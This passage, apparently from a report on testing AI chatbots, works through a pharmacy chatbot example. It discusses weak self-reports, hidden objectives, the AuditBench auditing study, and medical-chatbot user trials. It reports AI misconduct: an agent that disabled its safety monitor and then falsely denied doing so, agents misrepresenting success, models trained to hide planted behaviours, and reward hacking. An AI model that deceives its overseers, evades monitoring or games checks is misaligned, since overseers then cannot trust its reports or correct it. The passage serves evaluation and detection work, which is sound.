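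Zhang and colleagues caution that a poor score may come from a technical fault, and that a match with another model's style is evidence of substitution but not proof. Results from three resellers cannot be generalised to the other 14, still less to official providers, who have more to lose. A reseller that passes may also switch models the following week.

Unlike these researchers, the pharmacy has no official version of its chatbot to compare with, but it can use the chatbot's March replies as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. It should choose prompts whose answers don't depend on the day's stock, or the test will raise an alarm whenever a product sells out. "Can you help me choose a thermometer?" would work if the chatbot answers it in general terms.

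The pharmacy also has to decide how often to test the chatbot. With monthly tests, the chatbot could answer 6,000 customer questions before a change is noticed, and more if the first test misses it. More frequent tests shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. Even with monthly tests, a false-alarm rate of 5% per test gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 11% for a rate of 1%. An alarm won't show whether the chatbot has become worse, so the pharmacy will have to ask it the 600 dose questions again.

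## Asking a system about itself and watching what it does

The pharmacy could simply ask the chatbot whether it gives dose advice, which would take less work than putting 600 dose questions to it. Drug trials have no equivalent, because a drug cannot answer questions about itself.

Testers use language in three ways. They can ask for a self-report, which is whatever a system says about its own aims, rules or past actions, and is evidence of how it describes itself. They can give the system a task and watch what it does, which is evidence of how it behaves in similar conditions. Or they can stage a conflict between its purpose and some temptation, for example by playing a customer who begs for a dose because the pharmacist has gone home. The system's response is evidence of what it does when a situation pulls it away from its purpose.

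### How well self-reports match conduct

A language model answers questions about itself as it answers any others, by picking likely words. If the pharmacy asks its chatbot what it is for, the chatbot may repeat the supplier's undisclosed standing instructions. It may also give a plausible but invented answer, as the New York chatbot did when it said reporters could use it for professional business advice.

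Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, measured how well models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Each model answered a 300-item questionnaire 30 times, with every item asked in a new conversation. The items covered known habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and Contreras grouped the answers into five traits. The models then responded to 20 ordinary requests, producing 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of these for the same traits.

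The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions matched poorly with how people rated their behaviour. The average correlation between self-reports and ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The ratings were noisy, but correlations of 0.55 or more were still possible, so noise alone doesn't explain the low figure. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Wordiness was a partial exception at 0.40, though that figure is very uncertain with only 25 models.

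A second study found conditions in which self-reports predict behaviour better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that earlier researchers had asked questions too general to be useful, since broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly even in people. They asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as turning over cards carefully in a game of risk, and then had the models carry out the task in the same conversation. The correlation between stated intention or attitude and conduct averaged 0.40 over three tasks, which is within the usual range for people. It was highest for honesty about the model's own confidence (0.67) and lowest for the card game (0.22). Answers to general personality questions predicted almost nothing.

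Some of that agreement may come from the conversation, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. The link held up better for behaviour that was stable from one conversation to the next. In a test of implicit bias within a single conversation, the more firmly a model declared that it would sort people without bias, the more stereotyped its choices were.

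If a tester asks the pharmacy's chatbot "Do you ever give dose advice?" and then asks a dose question in the same conversation, the chatbot may look more consistent than it will be with customers. A customer's conversation doesn't include the tester's first question, so the relevant results come from asking the two questions in separate conversations.

### Why a denial is weak evidence

Suppose the pharmacy asks its chatbot whether it steers customers towards expensive brands, and the chatbot says no. A chatbot without a hidden aim would give the same answer as one built to conceal its aim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* notes that a scheming system, by definition, tries to hide the aim it is pursuing.

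The weakness can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before the question, that the system has the hidden aim. Let *d*₁ be the chance that a system with the aim denies it, and *d*₀ the chance that a system without it does so. After a denial, the probability of a hidden aim is

*pd*₁/(*pd*₁ + (1 − *p*)*d*₀).

If *p* is 10%, *d*₁ is 95% and *d*₀ is 99%, a denial lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.6%, while an admission would raise it to about 36%. The question is worth asking, because it takes little effort and an admission would be informative, but a denial is the likely answer and should not reassure the pharmacy. Asking a hundred times would not help, since a system built to deny the aim will keep denying it.

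A denial may also be false without any attempt to deceive. The database might list only expensive brands correctly, and nothing in the model's text would reveal this. Or training might have given the model a tendency it cannot describe.

Models can also give false accounts of what they have just done. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case involving one of its agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. A programmer had asked the agent to move a program, and the agent removed the program's safety monitor to match the code it was copying. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent then told the programmer it had not removed the monitor. The agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation,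 so the case does not show that the agent intended to deceive.

Such cases seem uncommon but not very rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real programming sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In programming, the code and the record of commands show what the agent did. A pharmacy that asks its chatbot "Did you check the database before you answered?" should likewise compare the reply with the database's own log, if the supplier will provide it.

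Ordinary answers can contain information that a direct question misses. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) instructed a small open model to have a secret desire to harm the user but to act helpfully, because the situation offered no opportunity for harm. The model then gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious. A base model, which is trained only to continue text, then calculated how probable each remaining answer was after two descriptions of the assistant, one with the secret desire and one neutral. Over 30 answers, this comparison separated the secretly hostile version from the ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model that wrote the answers scored 0.36 when asked to judge which instructions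 lay behind them.

A base model from a different developer did nearly as well, so a tester might apply the method to a black box using only its replies and a freely available model. However, the tester has to guess the secret to describe it. Amram also planted the secret in the instructions of small models, and an aim that arises in training might leave fainter traces or none.

### Watching conduct and staging a conflict

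Contreras concludes that claims about a model's caution or helpfulness should rest on rated samples of its behaviour. The earlier tests of the pharmacy's chatbot all use such samples, and they would catch a chatbot that states doses whenever anyone asks. They are less likely to catch a tendency that appears only under pressure or when there is something to gain. For example, a chatbot asked only about opening hours would have no occasion to favour one brand over another.

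In case studies published in 2026, Anthropic distinguishes two ways a model can fail in a staged conflict. In harmful compliance, the model carries out a user's harmful request. In what the company calls agentic misalignment, the model acts against the user's instructions for some motive of its own. The examples include altering records and hiding a change to a program.

The pharmacy would need a different scene for each behaviour. To test for harmful compliance, a tester could play a customer who pleads for a dose. To test for a bias towards expensive brands, the tester could ask plainly for the cheapest suitable product when it is in stock. Each scene also needs a version without the pressure. If the chatbot states a dose whether the customer pleads or asks calmly, the pleading made no difference, and the tester has found an ordinary breach of scope.

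If the chatbot fails, the tester knows that it can behave this way, but not how often real customers will create the same pressure. A single failure also doesn't show that the model has a lasting aim, because the scenario may have pushed it towards that response. A pass is harder to interpret, since the tester may have chosen the wrong temptation and some models can recognise that they are being tested.

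### Machine psychology

Psychologists have long had to study minds from outside, and some researchers now apply their experiments to language models. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) call this approach "machine psychology" in their paper of the same name. Benchmarks usually measure how well a model performs, while machine psychologists look for the pattern behind its answers so that they can predict what it will do in new situations. They can study models whose developers disclose nothing.

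Hagendorff and colleagues are wary of questionnaires, because a model's answers about its personality or morals change with the wording of the prompt. They prefer experiments that test a hypothesis. If the system has property X, it should do Y, and if it lacks X, it should do Z. The experimenter must then rule out other reasons for Y. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot refuses "How many ibuprofen can I take?" It may have classified this as a dose question, or it may refuse any question that contains "how many" and the name of a medicine. "How many ibuprofen are in a box?" is a suitable control, because the chatbot would refuse it only if it were matching those words.

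Failing to do Y doesn't prove that X is absent, either. People who can add sometimes get a sum wrong, and psychologists distinguish such lapses in performance from a lack of competence. A model may likewise fail a reasoning task in one format but solve it when the prompt asks it to write out its steps.

Hagendorff and colleagues also give rules for writing prompts:

- Use new material. A model has probably met well-known experiments in its training data and may repeat the published answer, so the tester should keep the structure of the task and change the wording, characters and order of events.
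- Write many versions of each task, because a small change of wording can alter the result.
- Shuffle the order of the options. Models can give too much weight to whatever comes last, and they can favour common words or the answer that occurred most often in earlier examples.
- Report settings such as the degree of randomness, and repeat each run.

The first rule also matters for interpreting progress. GPT-3 (2020) made some of the same errors of judgement as people, and later models mostly do not. This may be because they reason better or because their training data included the experiments.

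*Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that a test validated on people may measure something else in a model. The paper distinguishes a test's reliability, the stability of its scores, from its validity, whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A tester can make a model's scores perfectly repeatable by always taking the most probable next word, but this covers only a small part of what the model may do and doesn't make the test more valid.

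One researcher concluded from a test that GPT-4 could work out what another person believes, and another reversed the result with trivial changes to the questions. Even simple rewording can change the result. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that three equivalent ways of giving the same personality test to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models led to very different scores.

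Löhn and colleagues set out seven requirements for a test. It should be reliable and valid for the models under study, suit the kinds of input and output they can handle, and be new to them. A test used to compare several models must be valid for all of them. Translations need to be validated separately, and the whole procedure should be open to others. Löhn and colleagues then checked 25 studies, most of which examined only GPT models. In 18, the researchers did not try to check validity. In 16, they did nothing to prevent a model's earlier exposure to test material from affecting the results, and nine of those studies did not mention the issue.

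*Position* (2025) calls for tests designed specifically for AI and argues that it is an ontological error to read a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait. Better tests alone may not be enough. Contreras built a questionnaire from habits that models show, and it still failed to predict their conduct, so the failure cannot be due to human vocabulary. The questionnaire's internal consistency was excellent, which also confirms that reliability does not guarantee validity.

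The objection is weaker when the test resembles the system's job. A tester who infers from a questionnaire that a model is "conscientious" has to show that the word means something for a model. The pharmacy only wants to know whether its chatbot says generics are sold out when they are on the shelf, and it can check that without deciding what personality the chatbot has.

### AuditBench: searching for a behaviour nobody has named

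The pharmacy has a particular suspicion to test, but often a tester has none and must find out whether anything is wrong at all. To study this harder problem, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether someone who doesn't know what it is can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game of this kind that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its work was scored and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered it. People cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, and researchers can learn little about other models from studying one.

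Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and made four versions for each behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The researchers trained every model not to admit its behaviour.

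The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target, followed up whatever looked odd and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 per set. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded and what control over the target it needed.

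| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success | Control required |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | Send messages and add standing instructions |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% | The same |
| The three techniques below, without automatic batches | 34.5–35.0% | As below |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tester supplies | 51.6% | Write the start of the target's own reply |
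| Batches in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% | Control the markers that show who is speaking |
| Batches of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% | Remove the chat format altogether |

Ordinary chat worked better than the targets' denials might suggest, because the investigator could watch how they behaved. For example, the investigator reliably noticed flattery in everyday replies. Tools that read or altered the target's internal calculations could help with some targets, but none matched the three best methods. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The targets it affected often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

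### Why varied probes helped

The techniques in the last three rows gave no advantage when the investigator had to use them by itself. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it. When the investigator could write the opening of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. In the batch versions, a second model wrote 20 or 100 different situations at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

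Varied probes matter because a hidden behaviour may appear only when something triggers it. If one situation in 50 would reveal the behaviour, the detection formula gives ten independent probes an 18% chance of including such a situation, and 100 probes an 87% chance. Rewordings of a single idea add much less because they are not independent.

The model that praised only Anthropic's researchers would have denied doing so if asked, but text it wrote in another role revealed the trigger. The investigator rarely found the behaviour through ordinary chat, since it had no reason to claim to work for Anthropic. When the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked there. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different companies, and it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model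 and 14 of 16 on another.

Finding evidence was still easier than interpreting it. One target became steadily more excitable as conversations went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy even though Petri's summaries described it explicitly. Access to Petri's records helped the investigator find another model's habit of deferring to mistaken users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 in 64 attempts. But the records also distracted it from its own ideas, and its successes with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37.

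### Why success depended on the target

The four versions of each model showed the same behaviour, but two had learned it from invented documents that described the assistant behaving this way, and two from sample conversations in which the assistant did so. Some versions had also been trained more thoroughly than others not to admit it. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from conversations.

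Plain-text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time with the versions trained on documents. Those versions had read descriptions of their own behaviour and could produce similar ones when continuing a text. The versions trained on conversations had only seen examples of the behaviour. In the hardest group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and nine of the twelve tools lowered it.

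The 58% should not be read as a detection rate for real products, because nobody knows which group a real system with a hidden aim would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours added by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually. All the main results also come from one base model. On the other hand, the investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might need less help to vary its probes.

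An outsider would also have trouble repeating the best methods. Sheshadri and colleagues call them black-box tools because they use no internal calculations, but they rely on writing the assistant's words, switching roles or removing the chat format, and a consumer chat window lets users write only their own messages. Even the 35.5% came from an investigator that could add standing instructions, whereas only the supplier can add them to the pharmacy's system. The pharmacy can still have another model write a hundred very different customer messages. AuditBench gives a reason to expect this to help, but it did not test large batches of ordinary messages on their own.

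### Training a model to admit hidden objectives

AuditBench's targets had learned to deny their behaviour when asked, but other researchers have tried to teach models to admit it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, retrained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In each conversation the model answered a factual question, and in half of them its answer was wrong. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

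They then gave the model two objectives at once. In one task it had to book flights for visitors to a conference, while secret instructions told it to use only American Airlines even though that cost far more. In another it acted as a tutor and had to coax an email address out of the student. The instructions told it to keep the second objective confidential. When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The retrained version nearly always admitted it, and almost never claimed to have one when it did not. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

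Questioning worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question and then allowed freer answers, because the model tended to stay consistent with its first admission. Asking whether it had done harm worked less well, partly because booking an expensive flight is not obviously harmful. The retrained model still carried out its secret objectives about as often as before, so the training made the problem easier to detect but did not remove it.

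The secret was always in the model's instructions, so the model could in effect read it out. An objective acquired in training might be harder to report. The method also requires retraining, which rules it out for most outsiders. Li and colleagues used an OpenAI service that lets customers retrain a copy of GPT-4.1. A pharmacy cannot retrain a finished product. Even if it could identify the underlying model and retrain a copy, that copy would lack the supplier's instructions.

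Developers can use such training themselves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model writes a separate confession after its main answer and is rewarded for honesty in that confession, however well it did the task. The paper's own method puts the honest persona in an add-on that stays switched off while the model works, so that training in honesty cannot change the model's normal behaviour. An outsider could ask a supplier for these confessions, but before relying on them would need to compare them with a record of what the system did.

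### How an automated auditor's briefing changes the result

AI investigators make it affordable to run thousands of varied conversations, but their findings depend on their setup. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues studied this in *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026) using Petri, in which an auditor model invents a scene and plays everyone in it, a target model responds, and a judge model scores the record. They paired each of two auditors (GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5) with each of two targets (Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash), and used a panel of three judges to score the records from 1 to 10. All the scenes involved programming.

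They changed only the material they gave the auditor. In some audits, the auditor could look through a real program for inspiration, a method other researchers had found made scenes more realistic. In others, it could read records of the target's behaviour on an existing test. They looked for three faults: following harmful instructions, giving in when a user insisted on a bad change, and reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task.

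The briefing made a large difference for reward hacking. The real program reduced the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Scores in the other two were already near the minimum. The records of past behaviour raised the score in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the short summary of the existing test, without any records, so it probably did not come mainly from the auditor learning the target's weaknesses from the records. The summary may have given the auditor a better idea of what to look for and how to provoke it.

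Neither kind of material consistently changed the scores for the other two faults, and the records did not help when the researchers framed reward hacking differently. The fall in scores with a real program could mean that more realistic scenes give a truer picture, or that the program kept the auditor from inventing a strong enough temptation. The judges' realism ratings rose in the two combinations where the scores fell, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

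A score from such an audit therefore depends on the auditor and the briefing as well as the target, and it is not the rate at which the fault occurs in real use. If the pharmacy uses an AI auditor in March and again in April, it should keep the same auditor model, briefing and judge. Otherwise a higher score in April might come from a better briefing, even if nobody had changed the chatbot.

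## Trials with users and monitoring after release

An AI auditor can simulate thousands of customers, but it cannot show how real customers will use a chatbot. They may leave out an important detail, misread a reply or ignore it. Drug developers have a similar problem, because a drug that works in the laboratory may not work in people. They therefore test drugs on people in stages and keep watching for harm after approval.

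### What each stage of drug testing is for

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals to judge whether it is safe enough to try on people, and files the results before the first human trial. The FDA gives companies wide latitude in designing their trials, as long as they protect the participants and take account of what they already know about the drug.

Phase 1 mainly tests a drug's safety in a small number of people. BrightFocus' *Phases of Clinical Trials* explains that testing normally stops there unless the trial achieves the main outcomes set in its original design. In phase 2, researchers look for signs that the drug works against the disease and for the best dose, which RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* describes as the one that keeps the benefit with the fewest side effects. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 people and supplies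 most of the safety evidence. The health website MedShadow notes that these larger and longer trials are more likely to reveal rare or delayed side effects.

Even a phase 3 trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take the drug, the detection formula gives a 74% chance that none of them will have it. Companies and regulators therefore continue to collect evidence after approval, partly through studies known as phase 4.

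Sean Khozin, who formerly worked on digital innovation at the FDA, suggests similar stages for the AI tools that drug developers use. In Khozin's *AI in Drug Development*, early tests measure accuracy and later ones measure whether a tool improves decisions. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the stages might look like this:

| Stage for a drug | What it is meant to find out | Rough equivalent for the chatbot |
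|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Whether the drug is safe enough to try on people | Test questions, staged conflicts and automated audits |
| Phase 1 | What harm it does to a few closely watched people | A few volunteers use the chatbot while a pharmacist reads every reply |
| Phase 2 | Whether it seems to work, and at what dose | More volunteers try versions with different standing instructions and filters |
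| Phase 3 | Whether patients do better with it than without it | Website visitors get either the chatbot or an ordinary stock page, at random |
| Phase 4 | What happens in wide use | Staff review samples of real conversations and collect complaints |

Very few of the tools Khozin discusses have gone beyond tests on existing data. Skipping the middle stages matters because a system's score when tested alone does not necessarily predict how well people will do with it.

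### Using a chatbot to make medical decisions

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested that assumption in a randomised trial. Their preprint came out in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK, most with no medical training. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was always out of breath. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had decided in advance which course of action was right.

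The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Members of the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models alone. The results below come from the publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

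| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. A tester who had seen only the models' own scores would have expected chatbots to help people greatly in identifying conditions.

Because participants were assigned at random, the results support the causal conclusion that access to these chatbots did not improve people's decisions on these scenarios. The table shows that the models could identify the condition from the doctors' full description, so most of the loss in identifying conditions must have occurred in the conversation or in how people interpreted it. The models alone chose the wrong action in almost 44% of cases, so better communication could not have solved the whole problem.

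The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports three difficulties. People often did not know what to tell the model, slight changes in a question could produce very different answers, and many replies mixed good and bad advice that people could not tell apart. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from the users, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and the model suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones. The estimate of half is rough because the researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand.

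Two other participants started with the same facts, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that it had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told the user to go to an emergency room. Bean attributes the difference to "very, very small words", but "suddenly" is also medical information, since a sudden severe headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. The model was right to treat the second message as more urgent, but it should have asked the first user how the headache had begun before reassuring them. Bean similarly argues that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, so that users don't have to compose the perfect question.

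Simulated conversations did not predict these problems either, according to the press release. This is a reason to be cautious about AI auditors that play the user, since they may describe symptoms more completely than a worried person would.

Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that people may behave differently with their own symptoms than with invented ones. It is hard to say which way this would change the results, because participants had a doctor's written description, which real patients lack, but could not feel the pain or answer questions that the description left open.

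The models were also old by the time of publication. OpenAI replied that it had retired the tested version, and that its current models were much better at health questions and asked follow-up questions about six times as often. More questions should reduce one cause of the gap. But OpenAI's figures describe the models' behaviour, and only another trial with people could show whether people now make better decisions. Mahdi says that AI systems need tests with real users just as new drugs need clinical trials.

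### Written emergencies and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it without users and published their results in *Nature Medicine* that February. They wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and three doctors used professional guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the researchers then presented each case in 16 versions, which produced 960 replies. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance.

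ChatGPT Health did well with moderately urgent cases but recommended too much care in 65% of the non-urgent cases and too little in 52% of the emergencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians. In one asthma case it noted early signs of respiratory failure but still advised the patient to wait. The researchers also found that its alerts directing people to a crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

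The 52% figure is much less solid than one would expect from 960 replies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the published data and found that the figure rested on four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, which gave 64 replies, and 33 of these recommended too little care. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33, so the failure rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. The average of two such different rates is a poor guide to emergencies in general. A doctor who reviewed a sample of replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues also disagreed with the original researchers' view that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

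In the original test, ChatGPT Health was told to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. To find out how much such instructions matter, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six other leading models in four formats. They had an AI model rewrite the cases in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. The table shows how often the models seemed to recommend too little care in the four emergencies.

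| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Too little care |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | One of four letters | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |

The two AI judges had labelled every free-text answer that counted as a failure "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". But many of these answers told the patient to see someone that day, and to go to an emergency department if a glucose reading was high or they could not take one. The judges had to reduce this advice to a single letter, and they chose the less urgent option. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

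Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, so these results do not clear it. The answers were also generated anew for each format, so some of the difference may lie in the advice itself and not in how the judges scored it. The criticism does not affect the finding about crisis alerts, but it does show that a failure rate from written cases can triple when the format changes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and supplying scripted answers before judging its advice. That would be closer to a real consultation, though a script still cannot reproduce a patient who leaves out the important symptom.

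### A trial for a harmful effect

Researchers can also run a trial to see whether access to AI helps people do something dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a set of biology tasks in a laboratory. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each person was in. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

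The trial had so few successes that it could not rule out even a doubling of the success rate. It also does not cover the stronger models released since. However, it does show that researchers can directly measure a model's effect on people, whereas a benchmark of biological knowledge would measure only what the model can answer.

### What a trial needs from an AI product

Trials with users need an outcome chosen in advance, a defined group of users, something to compare the product with, and a version that stays the same. For many AI products, at least one of these is hard to arrange.

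Suppose the pharmacy wants to know whether its chatbot helps people find out what is in stock. It could randomly show half of its website visitors the chatbot and the other half an ordinary stock page, then ask them whether the product they wanted was available. The outcome would be the share who answered correctly. If 80% of people with the stock page are right and the chatbot raises this to 85%, the pharmacy would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the site has 200 visitors a day and one in ten answers, the trial would take three months. The supplier would have to leave the chatbot unchanged during that time, or at least tell the pharmacy about any update.

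A trial of a general assistant has to focus on one use, as Bean and colleagues did with decisions about symptoms. The choice of comparison also determines what question the trial answers. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists trials that compare doctors with models, doctors who use a model with doctors who don't, and a model alone with a model working alongside a doctor. A chatbot could do worse than a doctor and still do better than an internet search, which is the more relevant comparison for someone who cannot get an appointment.

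The primer also says that choosing which outcome to measure is difficult. Patient survival matters most, but many things besides the chatbot affect it. The accuracy of a decision is easier to link to the chatbot but matters less in itself. The pharmacy has the same choice between checking whether visitors got the right stock information and checking whether they went home with a suitable medicine.

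Khozin proposes testing AI in randomised trials with adaptive designs, which allow planned updates during a trial while keeping the statistics valid. This is his reply to developers, who often object that AI changes too quickly for randomised trials. He thinks AI tools that promise clinical benefits should meet the same standard of evidence as the treatments they are meant to improve or replace. That standard is reasonable for a system that tells people whether to call an ambulance, but it would be excessive for one that gives opening hours, where a wrong answer usually means a wasted journey.

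### VITAL and the context of use

In November 2026 a group from AstraZeneca, IQVIA, NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine proposed a way to match the evidence to the risk. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, describe a framework for AI agents that help to develop drugs, for example by recommending hospitals for a clinical trial. It has four layers:

1. **Context and risk.** The organisation writes down who will use the agent, for what, with which data, which decisions it may influence, what it must not do and when it must hand over to a person.
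2. **Controls.** The organisation limits the agent's permissions, records what it does and puts someone in charge of approving changes.
3. **Behaviour.** Testers examine the steps the agent took as well as its final answer, using repeated runs, awkward scenarios and expert review.
4. **Evidence.** The organisation keeps a record that an auditor could follow, including which changes will require new tests.

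The third layer matters because a mistake can go unnoticed in a plausible answer. An agent might read a trial's requirements correctly and retrieve accurate records about each hospital, but fail to pass on which hospitals currently have room for patients. Its ranking would be wrong but look sensible, and a person who saw only the ranking could not find the fault. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore count human review as a safeguard only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to step in.

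The amount of testing depends on a risk score,

*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(patient).

*A* runs from 1, for an agent that only looks things up, to 10, for one that changes how it makes decisions. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, with higher values for actions that are hard to undo and outputs that are hard to explain. The multiplier for effects on patients goes up to 3. An agent that recommends hospitals scores 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 ≈ 6.9, a moderate risk. One that compares designs for a clinical trial scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 30.4, a very high risk.

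VITAL was not designed for shops, but its formula shows how much the score depends on what the pharmacy says its chatbot is for. A chatbot that looks up stock might score 1 × 1 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is low, while one that recommends doses might score 5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 ≈ 34, close to the top category. Burugupalli and colleagues say that *A* should reflect what an agent could do if a safeguard failed, not just what it is allowed to do. By that principle, the pharmacy should not accept the low score merely because the supplier has told the chatbot not to discuss doses.

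Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are illustrative. When they tried a narrower range of multipliers, three of their four example systems moved down a category. Two of the four are real AstraZeneca systems and two are hypothetical, and the researchers have not yet shown that the framework catches faults that ordinary validation misses. They plan to test this in a study of 12 to 18 months, which will also measure whether independent assessors assign the same risk category. VITAL also depends on records of the agent's steps, software versions and data sources. An outside tester can use the first layer and some of the tests, but would need the supplier's cooperation for most of the rest.

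### Reporting harm after release

Once a drug is on the market, its manufacturer must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days. Doctors and patients can report side effects themselves, and anyone can search the agency's database. A report does not prove that the drug caused the problem, but many similar reports can reveal a harm that was too rare to appear in the trials.

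The rules for AI are newer and cover much less. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Where | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
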